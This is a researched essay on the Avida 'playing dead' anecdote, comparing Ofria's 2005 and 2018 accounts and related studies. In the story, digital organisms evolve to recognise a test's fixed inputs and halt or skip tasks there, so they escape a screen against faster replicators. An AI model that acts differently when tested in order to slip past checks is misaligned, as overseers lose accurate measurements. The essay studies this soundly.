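# The Avida "playing dead" story: digital organisms that hid their replication rate from a test

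## Avida and the isolated test of a mutant

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, once tried to stop a population of self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He ran each new mutant alone in a test and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The programs sped up anyway. The mutants that spread behaved differently when given the numbers Ofria supplied in the test, so the test did not measure how fast they replicated in the population.

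Ofria told the story to the journalist Carl Zimmer for a 2005 article in Discover, where he summed up the programs' behaviour as playing dead. He gave a second account in 2018. Both accounts depend on details of Avida, the software that ran the programs.

### Digital organisms

Avida dates from the summer of 1993, when Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined the physicist Chris Adami to build a platform for evolution experiments on computer programs. Adami had been working with Tierra, Thomas Ray's earlier system, in which programs copied themselves inside a shared memory and slowly became shorter because shorter programs take less time to copy. Adami also wanted programs to evolve solutions to mathematical problems. He compared each program's input numbers with its output numbers and gave the program extra processing time if an output was the sum of two inputs. Avida kept this arrangement, as Ofria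 and Wilke recount in their chapter *Avida*, which also describes the software in detail.

A digital organism is a short program, its genome, together with the virtual processor that runs it. The genome is a string of instructions from a set of 26, each of which does something small, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, jumping to another place in the program or copying a single instruction. Any instruction is legal in any position, so a randomly changed genome always runs, though it may do nothing useful. The processor has three registers that each hold one 32-bit number, two stacks that store more numbers, and an input and an output buffer. The organism uses these buffers to read numbers from its environment and write results back. The inputs are random binary numbers, according to *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2016).

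Each organism in Avida has to copy itself, using code in its own genome. It first allocates memory for an offspring, then runs a loop (the copy loop) that copies the genome one instruction at a time, and finally executes a divide instruction that splits off the copy. In a 2003 experiment, reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started every population from a hand-written ancestor of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 were filler. The ancestor's gestation time, the number of processor cycles it used to produce one offspring, was 189, at one instruction per cycle.

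Mutations occur when the copy instruction writes a random instruction in place of the right one, or when Avida inserts or deletes an instruction in the offspring at division. Lenski and colleagues set the copying error rate at 0.0025 per instruction and the chances of an insertion and a deletion at 0.05 each per genome. Offspring of the 50-instruction ancestor therefore had 0.225 mutations on average, and about one in five differed from its parent.

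The organisms compete for space. In the 2003 experiment the world had 3,600 cells, each with room for one organism. A newborn went into its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, killing any organism already there. Avida chose the cell without regard to the occupant's abilities. Organisms that produce offspring more often fill more cells, and over many generations their descendants take over.

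They also compete for processing time. Avida hands out cycles in rounds called updates, with an average of 30 cycles per organism in each. An organism's share is proportional to its merit, a unitless number that is meaningful only relative to other organisms' merit. An organism with twice the merit of its neighbour executes twice as many instructions in the same period.

### Two ways to replicate faster

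An organism can replicate faster by needing fewer cycles per offspring or by getting more cycles. Both kinds of improvement appear in the genealogy that Lenski and colleagues traced for one population and list mutation by mutation in their *Supplementary Information* (2003). The third step added a second copy instruction to the copy loop, so each pass copied two instructions instead of one, and the replication rate rose by 36%. At step 17 the organism gained its first task, and the rate doubled.

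A task is a logic operation on the input numbers. Only one of the 26 instructions performs logic. It is nand ("not and"), which takes two 32-bit numbers, compares them bit by bit, and returns 0 where both have a 1 and 1 everywhere else. An organism has to build every other operation out of nand instructions, and the standard rewards rise with the smallest number of them that the operation requires: for *n* nand operations, Avida multiplies merit by 2 to the power *n*. The nine tasks that Lenski and colleagues rewarded, which later became the default environment, are these:

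| Task | Output bit is 1 where | Nand operations required | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input bit is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the two input bits are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both bits are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one bit is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one bit is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one bit is 1 and the other is 0, in a fixed order | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both bits are 0 | 4 | 16 |
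| XOR | the bits differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the bits are equal | 5 | 32 |

The multipliers compound, so an organism that performs all nine tasks has its merit multiplied by 2 to the power 25, or about 33 million. The most abundant organism at the end of the traced population performed all nine. Making the copy loop more efficient cannot raise the replication rate nearly as much, so most of the large jumps in replication rate in such an environment come from tasks.

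Avida compares each number an organism outputs with the numbers that organism took in, and gives the reward if all 32 bits are right, however the program computed them. It rewards each task once per life cycle. An organism's merit stays fixed until it divides, when parent and offspring both receive a new merit that reflects the tasks just completed. Ofria and Wilke say this delay puts young and old organisms on an equal footing, since newborns that started slow might never get far enough into their programs to perform a task.

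Merit and gestation time together give the replication rate:

replication rate = merit ÷ gestation time

In the 2003 experiment, an organism's basic merit was proportional to the length of its genome, so the ancestor's merit can be set at 50. Its gestation time was 189 cycles, which gives a replication rate of 50 ÷ 189, or about 0.26. Suppose a mutant of the same length performs NOT, which doubles its merit to 100, and the extra work adds 10% to its gestation time, making it about 208 cycles. The mutant's replication rate is about 0.48, or 1.8 times its parent's (2 ÷ 1.1). A task that doubles merit raises the replication rate as long as it less than doubles the gestation time. This follows the rule in *Tasks*, a page of Avida's documentation, that selection will typically favour a computation if it gains the organism more cycles than it uses.

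Avida's users usually call this ratio fitness, but it is an estimate of fitness. The developers of Avida-ED, the teaching version, tell students that it more precisely measures reproductive rate. As Covert (2010) explains in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, the ratio expresses how often an organism will divide under the best conditions, but a fast replicator can still die early if a neighbour's offspring lands in its cell.

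### Classes of mutation

Covert sorts mutations into four classes by comparing the mutant with its parent. A beneficial mutation raises the replication rate, a deleterious mutation lowers it, a neutral mutation leaves it unchanged, and a lethal mutation leaves the offspring unable to replicate. LaBar and Adami measure the difference with the selection coefficient *s*, which is the offspring's rate divided by the parent's, minus one. The imaginary NOT mutant above has an *s* of about 0.82. Ofria tried to eliminate all beneficial mutations, those with *s* above zero, by removing any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

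Experimenters choose the threshold that separates beneficial mutations from neutral ones. *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution*, an Avida study with populations of 3,600, counts a mutation as neutral if it changes fitness by less than one part in 3,600, or about 0.03%. Covert used a threshold of 1% in some of his experiments. A mutation that speeds up replication by 0.5% is beneficial under the first threshold but neutral under the second, and a population can accumulate many such mutations.

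The classes also describe only a mutation's immediate effect on one genetic background. Lenski and colleagues found 45 beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 deleterious steps on the traced line up to the first organism that performed EQU. The last deleterious step destroyed the NAND task and cut the replication rate to 0.49 of the parent's. The next mutation produced EQU but eliminated AND, and the rate rose eightfold. This matches the table, where gaining EQU multiplies the rate by 32 and losing AND divides it by 4. When the researchers reversed the deleterious mutation in the new organism, EQU disappeared.

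### The test environment

Experimenters cannot tell a mutation's class from the genome alone. LaBar and Adami stress that experimenters do not assign fitness in Avida and can only find an organism's fitness by running it through its life cycle. They compare this with bacteria, whose fitness biologists also have to measure by experiment.

The population is a poor place to take that measurement because a newborn has not yet completed a life cycle and may never do so. Ofria and Wilke report that when newborns replace random neighbours, about half of all organisms die before producing any offspring. Avida therefore includes a test environment, or Test CPU, a separate copy of the virtual hardware that holds one organism at a time. The software loads a genome into it and executes the instructions until the organism produces a viable offspring or a time limit runs out. The limit is necessary because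 no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish (the halting problem). Avida counts an organism that exceeds the limit as dead. If the offspring differs from its parent, the software runs the offspring too, by default through three levels of descent, in search of a genome that reproduces itself. The test measures the organism's merit, gestation time, replication rate and viability without disturbing the population.

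Researchers mostly use the test environment after an experiment is over. They can measure every ancestor in a line of descent, knock out instructions one by one to find which ones a task needs, or build and test every possible single mutant of a genome. While a population is evolving, Avida can also test each newborn before it enters the population, compare it with its parent, and use the result to determine what happens to it. Covert used such tests to switch off whole classes of mutation, and Ofria's screening rule relied on the same kind of measurement. Testing every newborn slows Avida down considerably.

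The test predicts how the organism will behave in the population. Ofria and Wilke call the test environments remarkably reliable in most circumstances but name two weaknesses. The test does not properly reproduce the levels of resources that run out in the population's environment, so an organism may earn a reward in the test that it could not have earned among its competitors. And because the organism is alone, the test misses any effect that other organisms have on it.

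The input numbers can also differ between the two settings, and Ofria's story depends on this difference. The instruction that writes an output also fetches a new input into a register. Two of the 26 instructions compare registers, one for equality and one for which value is smaller, and the result determines whether the program executes the next instruction. A program can therefore take one path on some inputs and another on the rest.

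For most organisms this makes no difference. A program that performs NAND correctly does so for any numbers it receives and takes the same number of cycles each time, and Covert describes gestation time as almost always deterministic. Repeating the isolated run for such an organism would give the same result. But once a genome contains a comparison that acts on an input, the organism's merit and gestation time may both vary with the numbers it reads. It then has no single replication rate, and a test that always supplies the same inputs measures the rate only for those inputs.

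## Ofria's two accounts, from 2005 and 2018

### The story as Ofria told it to Zimmer

Zimmer (2005) placed the story near the end of *Testing Darwin*, a feature article on what researchers were learning from Avida about six questions in evolution. The sixth question is what life on Earth will look like in the future. Zimmer starts with antibiotics, which people expected to eradicate many diseases until bacteria evolved defences. Ofria had found digital organisms just as hard to control.

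Zimmer writes that "not long ago" Ofria decided to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting. Whenever an organism mutated, he ran it through a special test and killed it if the mutation was beneficial. He expected this to end adaptation, but the organisms kept evolving new ways to process information, and they replicated faster. He eventually found that they had evolved to distinguish the test from their usual surroundings by the numbers he fed them, and that they "stopped processing numbers" when they received the test's numbers.

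Ofria told Zimmer, "If it was a test environment, they said, 'Let's play dead.'" He described the test as something that comes to kill the organisms, and said they avoid it and then go on with their lives. He also laughed at himself, saying he had been promoting Avida as a system in which a researcher knows everything and can control anything, yet he could not stop the organisms from adapting. "Life will always find a way", he concluded. Zimmer ends the story there and mentions no attempt to repair the test.

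### The story in the 2018 collection

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with digital evolution. Ofria, a co-author, contributed the story, which appears under the heading "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test". This account is more technical than Zimmer's and continues the story through two further rounds.

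It also gives Ofria's research question, which was how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate the benefit of performing tasks, which speeds up replication, from the benefit of robustness, a genome's ability to keep working after a mutation.

Robustness can outweigh speed when mutations are frequent. Suppose one organism produces 15 offspring in the time another produces 10. If mutations cripple 60% of the faster organism's offspring and 30% of the slower one's, the faster organism leaves six working offspring and the slower one leaves seven. A Caltech news release describes an experiment in which this happened. The researchers evolved 40 pairs of digital organisms, with one member of each pair at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant genotype from the low-mutation side replicated 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then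 had the two genotypes in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. As they raised the rate, the slower genotype won in every pair.

Such an effect is hard to see in a population that is still evolving, because the 32-fold reward for one task, EQU, would far outweigh the difference between six offspring and seven. If replication rates could not rise, any further success would have to come from robustness, so Ofria tried to disable every mutation that improved an organism's replication rate.

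Ofria set Avida to pause each time a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's replication rate in the isolated test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it. All other mutants stayed in the population, including those with harmful mutations. Replication rates held steady for a while, as he had expected, but then began to rise.

Ofria was confused at first, then discovered that he had been giving every mutant the same input numbers in the test environment. The organisms had evolved to recognise those numbers and halt their replication, so in the test they appeared not to replicate at all. Lehman and colleagues also call this "playing dead" and compare the test to a predator.

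Ofria first tried drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the population, so that organisms could no longer distinguish the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms now performed their tasks only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time. It has a 50% chance of not performing the task during the test, in which case it looks no faster than its parent and survives. Once in the population, it sometimes performs the task and replicates faster. The example assumes that Ofria tested each mutant only once.

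His second repair worked. He tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues do not say where he measured these rates. If he took them from the isolated test, an organism that performed its tasks intermittently could still have passed by luck, but the words "in real time" suggest that he used the organisms' performance in the population. Comparing organisms with their ancestors would also catch a series of gains each too small to detect between parent and offspring.

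The collection lists the anecdote under misspecified fitness functions, where experimenters select for something other than what they intended. In most of these cases, a system scores well without doing what the experimenters wanted. Karl Sims, for example, rewarded simulated creatures for average ground speed, hoping they would learn to walk, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. In Ofria's experiment, by contrast, the surviving organisms scored badly, because he was removing the ones that scored well.

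The anecdote printed just before Ofria's is a closer match. Neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the experimenters always presented the two in alternation. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. As in Ofria's case, the researchers had not noticed a regularity in their inputs. They solved the problem by randomising the order, but Ofria still needed another fix after randomising his inputs.

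### Where the accounts differ

| | Zimmer, 2005 | Lehman and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To see what happens if organisms cannot adapt | To separate the benefit of tasks from robustness to mutation |
| Rule | Kill any organism whose mutation is beneficial | Eliminate any mutant that replicates faster than its parent in the test |
| Replication rates | Organisms keep adapting and replicate faster | Rates hold steady for a time, then rise |
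| Cue | The numbers Ofria feeds to organisms in the test | The test's inputs, which Ofria had not been changing |
| Behaviour in the test | Organisms stop processing numbers | Organisms halt replication; after the first repair, they perform tasks only some of the time |
| Repairs | None mentioned | Random inputs, then tracking along lineages |
| Ending | Ofria cannot stop the organisms from adapting | Ofria stops the rise in replication rates |

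In both versions, Ofria tested mutants in isolation and removed the improved ones, the organisms evolved to react to the test's numbers, and replication sped up in the population. The two rules are also the same in practice, given what counts as a beneficial mutation in Avida. The fixed inputs in the 2018 version explain how the numbers could identify the test, which Zimmer leaves open.

The most important difference is what the organisms did when they received those numbers. An organism that stops performing tasks can still copy itself, only more slowly, whereas one that stops replicating produces no offspring, and the test counts it as dead.

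The two behaviours would produce different test results for the imaginary mutant from the previous section, which gains the task NOT. It replicates at a rate of about 0.48 in the population, against 0.26 for its parent. The test returns a rate of about 0.25 if the mutant skips NOT when it receives the test inputs but keeps copying itself, and zero if it stops copying itself. Neither figure is higher than the parent's, so the mutant survives either way, but Ofria would have seen very different data. Organisms that skipped their tasks would have looked like ordinary slow replicators, while those that halted would have looked dead. If the population kept growing faster while all its members tested as dead, something would obviously be wrong with the test.

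Zimmer may have compressed the story. Elsewhere in the *Discover* article he describes the numbers as the organisms' food, so a reader would assume that an organism that stops processing numbers has stopped eating. That is a reasonable popular description of a program that has shut down altogether, such as one stuck in an empty loop, which neither copies itself nor processes its inputs. On this reading, both accounts describe the same behaviour, and the 2018 wording is more exact.

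Alternatively, Zimmer's version may combine two rounds. In the 2018 account, organisms do withhold tasks while continuing to replicate, but only after Ofria has randomised the inputs. If he described both rounds to Zimmer, the recognition of the numbers could have come from one and the withheld tasks from the other. Neither text settles the matter. One reason to trust the 2018 version is that Ofria co-wrote it for readers who know the difference between a task and a replication, but Zimmer's is at least 13 years closer to the events.

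The different endings are harder to explain as a result of shortening the story. Ofria told Zimmer, in the present tense, that he could not get the organisms to stop adapting, but in the 2018 account he succeeded. He may have found the final fix only after the interview. He may also have had it already, and either he or Zimmer left it out because it would have spoiled a story about life always finding a way. If the fix did come later, the experiment was still unfinished when the article appeared, and the 2005 account covers only the earlier part of the events described in 2018.

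The two purposes are easier to reconcile. In Zimmer's account, the experiment aimed to stop adaptation. In the later account, stopping adaptation was a means of studying mutational robustness, which a journalist with only a paragraph for the story would probably leave out. However, experimenters in the same group used such tests for more than one purpose. In an interview for O'Neill's *Digital Evolution* (2003), the biologist Richard Lenski, Ofria's colleague at Michigan State, described testing every mutation before it entered the population and allowing or blocking it according to its effect on fitness. Lenski wanted to know how much neutral and harmful mutations matter for long-term adaptation, which requires blocking neutral or harmful mutations and allowing beneficial ones, the reverse of Ofria's rule. The interview makes it entirely plausible that Ofria had the necessary software by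 2005, but it does not show that the playing-dead experiment was part of Lenski's project.

### Changes between the preprint and the journal version

Lehman and colleagues revised the anecdote before it appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Most of the changes make it sound less like a contest. They cut the preprint's sentence "Evolution, however, proved him wrong", and changed Ofria "eventually won the fight against these clever organisms" to he "eventually found a successful fix". They edited other anecdotes similarly. For example, they cut the word "cleverly" from the one about food and poison, and stopped calling some of Sims's simulated swimmers "opportunists". The softer language in Ofria's anecdote therefore looks like part of a general edit, and is no reason to think that he had changed his mind about what happened.

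Two of the revisions do affect the meaning. In the preprint, replication rates "leveled out for a time" before rising again, which suggests that they had been climbing when the screening rule took effect. A reader could imagine Ofria switching the rule on partway through a run, with organisms that already performed some tasks. In the journal version, the rates "at first remained constant", which more naturally suggests that the rule held from the beginning. The starting point matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment, because organisms that already perform tasks have more code from which a reaction to particular numbers could evolve.

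The other revision concerns the second round. In the preprint, organisms "made use of the random numbers" to perform tasks some of the time, which became "made use of randomness" in the journal. The earlier phrase points to the inputs as the source of chance, which fits Avida well. For instance, a program might perform a task only when one input is larger than another, which would happen about half of the time. The later phrase would also cover other sources of chance.

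The two accounts agree on the most important points. In both, the organisms recognise the fixed inputs and stop replicating, randomising the inputs only partly solves the problem, and tracking along lineages solves it.

### Other occasions and missing details

Ofria had at least two other public opportunities to tell the story. On 13 February 2005, mrivorey (2005), a user of the technology site Slashdot, linked to the *Discover* article in a post titled *Digital Life and Evolution*. The post mentioned that digital organisms had once played dead to escape scientists' attempts to kill them. Ofria replied under the name mercere99, explaining why the origin of sex is a puzzle, why Avida's organisms would make poor computer viruses, and how his group was studying virus-like code inside Avida. He neither corrected the remark about playing dead nor added to it in those replies.

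The other occasion was the American Society for Microbiology's *MTS59* (2010), a 45-minute podcast episode in which Zimmer interviewed Ofria again. The show notes mention the evolution of complexity, self-sacrifice among organisms and evolved software that runs robots, but not the experiment. Announcing the episode in *New podcast*, Zimmer (2010) recalled the *Discover* cover story and singled out the robots as the new development since then.

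The two accounts leave out nearly everything that a scientific report of the experiment would contain. Neither gives a date, though Zimmer's "not long ago" puts the experiment before February 2005, and probably not many years before. Neither Zimmer nor Lehman and colleagues state the population size, the mutation rate, how long the population evolved or which tasks earned rewards. They print no genome, so nobody can check which instructions responded to the test inputs, or whether the organisms halted permanently or only during the test. They also report no measured replication rates, and the only figure in either account, the 50% in the second round, is part of a hypothetical example.

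Both accounts also omit the number of runs. If Ofria saw organisms play dead in one population, it may have been a rare accident of mutation, whereas seeing it in most of a large set of populations would suggest that evolution in Avida reliably exploits fixed test inputs. The accounts refer only to "the organisms" in general, which fits either case. Neither says whether the second round continued with the population that had already evolved to halt in the test or started again from a fresh ancestor. The intermittent performance of tasks could have evolved from code that already responded to inputs if the population was continued, but would have had to evolve from scratch if it was fresh.

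## What was published and what rests on recollection

The missing details would normally be in a research paper, but Ofria seems never to have published one on this experiment. The anecdote in the 2018 collection cites one paper, which describes a different experiment. Lehman and colleagues cite it only to introduce Ofria's subject, how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates.

Several published Avida studies resemble the story and could easily be mistaken for evidence that it happened. A published experiment includes a method, a number of runs and data that other people can check. Ofria's 2018 account is a first-hand report, so readers have to trust his memory and judgement. The 2005 Slashdot post is a retelling, which adds no evidence to the account it repeats. Zimmer's article is a mixture of the two, because it quotes Ofria for some of the story and paraphrases the rest.

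### The paper behind the citation

The cited paper is *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), by Claus Wilke, Ofria and others in *Nature*. It reports the experiment described in the Caltech news release, in which slower genotypes beat faster ones in all 12 competing pairs once the mutation rate was high enough. Each of the original 40 pairs of populations had its own ancestor, and both populations in a pair evolved in identical selective environments, so mutation rate was the only planned difference between them.

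The researchers wanted to test a prediction of quasi-species theory. When mutations are frequent, a successful genotype is surrounded by its own mutants, many of which mutate again. According to the theory, selection favours the cloud of related genotypes with the highest average replication rate, which may not be the cloud containing the fastest genotype. If replication rate is height on a landscape where similar genotypes lie close together, a genotype on a narrow peak replicates quickly but most of its mutants are far below it, while one on a plateau is slower but has mutants that replicate about as well as it does. The paper's full title ends with "survival of the flattest" because the slower genotypes that won the competitions were on flatter ground.

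A simplified calculation shows how the mutation rate can decide the winner. Let *w* be a genotype's replication rate, *U* the average number of mutations per offspring, and *h* the share of mutations that cripple the organism. An offspring escapes all crippling mutations with a probability of about e^(−*hU*), so the genotype produces working offspring at the rate

*w* × e^(−*hU*)

Suppose the fast genotype has *w* = 1.5 and *h* = 0.8, and the slow one has *w* = 1 and *h* = 0.4. The two rates are equal when *U* = ln(1.5) ÷ 0.4, or about 1.0. The fast genotype wins if offspring have fewer than about one mutation on average, and the slow one wins otherwise. The values of *h* are invented, but 1.5 is the fast genotypes' smallest advantage in replication rate across the 12 pairs.

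The populations in the 2001 experiment were almost certainly not the ones that played dead. Ofria's screening rule was meant to separate the effects of speed and robustness. The 2001 experiment separated them instead by having fast and robust genotypes compete at different mutation rates. Its abstract mentions no screening of mutants, and screening out the faster ones would have defeated the purpose, because the experiment needed pairs in which one had evolved to replicate much faster than the other.

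The citation helps a little in dating the screening experiment. According to Caltech's record of *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, *Nature* received the manuscript on 13 December 2000, so Ofria was studying high mutation rates by then. If the experiment belonged to the same line of work, it probably took place between about 2000 and 2004, which would fit Zimmer's "not long ago".

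### Covert's experiments with disabled mutations

The published work most similar to Ofria's experiment is Covert's dissertation, completed at Michigan State in 2010. Covert prevented deleterious mutations to see whether they help populations adapt in the long run. As in Ofria's experiment, the software tested each new mutant before it entered the population.

Covert then dealt with unwanted mutants in two ways. One was reversion, in which the software restored the parent's genome before the offspring entered the population. The drawback is that this reduces the total number of mutations. A quarter of offspring in Covert's populations received a mutation. If half of those mutations were deleterious, reverting them would leave only one offspring in eight with a new mutation, and the population might adapt more slowly for that reason alone.

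The other method, replacement, avoids this problem. The software restores the parent's genome, mutates it again and repeats the test until it finds a mutation of a permitted class. After 100 failed attempts, it sterilises the offspring. In the treatment that replaced both deleterious and lethal mutations, Covert counted 1,092,337 replacements in a sample taken at 200 points during the runs, and only 281 failed.

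By both of his accounts, Ofria removed the mutant itself rather than using either of these methods, so a parent lost any offspring that replicated faster than it did.

Covert ran 17 treatments and a control, each with 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms. All the organisms had genomes of 50 instructions, and each population evolved for 250,000 updates, or about 45,000 generations. At the end, Covert took the most abundant genotype from each population and compared the genotypes' median replication rates across treatments.

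| Mutations disabled | Number of treatments | Final replication rate compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Deleterious | 5 | Significantly lower in all five |
| Neutral | 5 | Significantly lower in three |
| Neutral and deleterious | 5 | Far lower in all five |
| Lethal only | 2 | No significant difference |

Some treatments in the first three rows also replaced lethal mutations, and some counted any change of less than 1% as neutral.

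Populations without deleterious mutations adapted less, although every such treatment had at least one population that did as well as the best in the control. Covert suggests that a population can get stuck with a genome that no single mutation improves, and may need a harmful mutation before it can adapt further, as happened on the way to EQU in the 2003 experiment by Lenski, Ofria and others. To test this, he started new populations from organisms that carried a harmful mutation suspected of opening a path to higher fitness, and others from their immediate ancestors, with all further deleterious mutations disabled. If the mutation had opened a path, the populations that started with it should end up fitter. Covert concludes that populations rarely get past a harmful mutation to a fitter genome, but that doing so transforms their later evolution.

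*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) followed in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It reports the same main result and further experiments on mutation rates and sexual recombination. The benefit of deleterious mutations shrank or disappeared when the mutation rate was much higher or much lower, but it persisted with recombination. Anyone can download the results from the Dryad repository as *Data from: Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations* (2013), an 11-megabyte set of files. The playing-dead experiment has no such public record.

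Covert's work shows that researchers could screen mutants at birth in Avida for tens of thousands of generations and get interpretable results. But it doesn't test Ofria's story, because none of the 17 treatments disabled beneficial mutations.

The direction of the screen determines whether a mutant that gets through by behaving differently in the test will then spread. In Covert's populations, a mutant whose harmful mutation looked harmless in the test would have entered the population and replicated more slowly than its competitors, and selection would usually have removed it. Under Ofria's rule, a mutant that looked slow in the test but was fast in the population would have entered and then spread. Covert's populations were under no comparable selection to evolve a response to the test, so the absence of any report of playing dead in them is no evidence against Ofria's account.

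### What Covert knew about earlier work

Covert warns that digital organisms are so complex that disabling a class of mutations "can trigger unanticipated responses", and goes on to discuss several side effects. Reversion reduces the supply of mutations, replacement makes the remaining classes more common, and a population deprived of neutral mutations may come to rely more on deleterious ones. None of these effects involves organisms behaving differently in the test than in the population, so the warning may not be an allusion to Ofria's anecdote, although it sounds like one and comes from the same university.

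One of Covert's precautions is relevant to the anecdote. A mutation sometimes damages an organism's copy loop so that it no longer copies its genome accurately. Its descendants may then gain or lose instructions even when Avida introduces no further mutation. Covert says these unstable genomes can confound any attempt to disable a class of mutations, so the software sterilised every organism that carried one, including those in the control populations. Lehman and colleagues don't mention any such precaution in Ofria's experiment. If he took none, some of the rise in replication rates could have come from changes that a screen triggered by mutations would have missed. Ofria would presumably have noticed this when he examined the organisms, but a published method would have settled the question.

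The dissertation also describes the state of the field in 2010. Avida could already test organisms in isolation, revert mutations and sterilise unstable genomes, but Covert had to add replacement, the controls for its side effects and the protection of nearly neutral mutations. Covert also says that nobody had done extensive research with entire classes of mutations disabled.

That is fairly good evidence that Ofria had not published his experiment by then. Covert was a doctoral student in computer science at Ofria's university, using Ofria's software and a method similar to his, so a paper on screening out beneficial mutations would have been an obvious citation. The word "extensive" is still consistent with a short, unpublished trial that went wrong.

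The earlier interview with Lenski also fits this history. In 2003 he was discussing how much neutral and harmful mutations matter in the long run, the question Covert answered seven years later. The group was therefore already working on a screening project before Zimmer's article appeared. Part of that project eventually led to publications, but Ofria's use of the method to block beneficial mutations apparently did not.

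### Whether the software makes the story plausible

Covert doesn't say when Avida's developers added reversion or which classes of mutation it covered. An old setting for blocking beneficial mutations would show that somebody had planned experiments like Ofria's, but it would be little evidence of how the organisms responded. Finding no such setting would prove even less, since Ofria was one of the developers and could have written the code himself for a single experiment.

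An organism that compares its inputs can replicate faster in one run than in another, but to play dead it must also replicate in one run and fail to replicate in the next. A formal vocabulary for Avida on Ontobee, a server for scientific vocabularies, allows for this. It defines a viable organism as one that can produce an offspring that can also replicate. It states that both viability and the logic operations an organism performs might depend on the seed, the integer that starts the pseudo-random number generator. More generally, it states that one genome can produce different behaviour in different computational environments.

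Seeds also suggest how a researcher might fix the inputs by accident. A pseudo-random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so a test that restarts its generator with the same seed for each organism gives every organism the same inputs. The numbers look random, so the researcher might not notice that they never change. This is only one possible explanation of Ofria's mistake, as he has not said how the inputs came to be fixed. The vocabulary also doesn't specifically link differences in viability to the inputs. It makes the behaviour in the story technically unsurprising, but it is not evidence that a population evolved it.

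### How reliable the 2018 collection is

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution and received 90 submissions. They compiled a "greatest hits" collection from these and made everyone who contributed to a selected submission a co-author. The paper has 53 authors and 32 anecdotes. These numbers do not give an acceptance rate, because some anecdotes combine several stories. One, for example, covers a camera lens more than 20 metres thick, a set of carbon atoms all placed at the same point in space, and an absurd arrangement of underground rock.

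A collection made this way cannot show how often evolution produces results an experimenter didn't intend. Researchers had no reason to submit an experiment that went as planned, such as a screening test that worked, and the organisers wanted stories that were scientifically important or entertaining.

The organisers also explain why so many of these stories have no paper. A researcher who finds that evolution has exploited a mistake usually sees this as a nuisance, fixes the mistake and returns to the original question. The stories then spread by word of mouth, which the organisers describe as prone to error and loss. The lack of a paper on Ofria's experiment is therefore weak evidence against it. He had set out to study robustness, and an account of how his screen failed would not have answered his question.

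Lehman and colleagues call the collection "fact-checked" in their abstract. This could mean anything from asking contributors to approve the final text to examining old genomes and log files. They describe how they called for anecdotes, selected them and handled authorship, but not how they checked them. Ofria's anecdote would have been among the harder ones to check, since there was no paper to compare it with. Its wording changed between the preprint and the journal version, but this does not show that anyone checked the facts.

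Other anecdotes in the collection have firmer support. In one, Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The algorithm found layouts that scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert dismissed them as chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that "cannot be thought as a solution" by anyone with the least experience of seismic data. That verdict is quoted from an earlier publication that Schoenauer wrote for another purpose, so readers can check the anecdote against it. Lehman and colleagues list the work among the few such surprises that had already appeared in print.

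The food-and-poison anecdote from the previous section also has an associated paper, by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, on how neural networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. The researchers could support their explanation by inspecting the networks. The best ones had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, so they could not have been telling food from poison by sight. Ofria has not published any of these organisms' genomes, but he must have had similar evidence in them, because he could hardly have discovered the response to the test inputs without examining the programs or experimenting with the inputs.

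Ofria's anecdote more closely resembles one about a 1997 university class in which students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One program evolved to open with a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed. Lehman and colleagues cite papers on the technique behind the winning program, but none on the tournament. In both cases, the citations show that the contributor was working in the relevant field, but the account of the event rests on the contributor's word.

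Lehman and colleagues defend their use of such testimony by arguing that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is a reasonable basis for accepting Ofria's statement that he was confused when replication rates began to rise. It doesn't extend to his explanation of the rise, since a researcher can be sincerely surprised and still misidentify the cause. A better reason to trust his explanation is that he had helped to write Avida, and few people were better qualified to work out what its organisms were doing.

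The author list offers a little more support. It includes Ofria's Avida colleagues Adami and Lenski, who were well placed to object if the anecdote contradicted what they knew of the group's work. But contributors to a paper with 53 authors don't necessarily check one another's stories, and neither Adami nor Lenski vouches for this one in the text.

### The weight of the 2005 article

Zimmer's article shows that Ofria did not make up the story for the 2018 collection. A national magazine had printed its central claims by February 2005, when the experiment was recent and Ofria's colleagues could easily have contradicted them. The 2018 version repeats those claims with more technical detail. If Ofria had embellished the story over years of retelling it at conferences, the two versions would probably differ more.

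The Avida developers evidently thought well of the article as a whole, since they refer students to it for background in Avida-ED's *Avida ED LabBook*. But the article is a long feature on many experiments, so their recommendation is not a specific endorsement of the few sentences on playing dead.

Ofria's joke to Zimmer about having promoted Avida as a system that gives researchers full control is also consistent with the published record. In March 2004, less than a year before the article, he and Wilke published a description of Avida in which they promised "detailed control over experimental settings and protocols".

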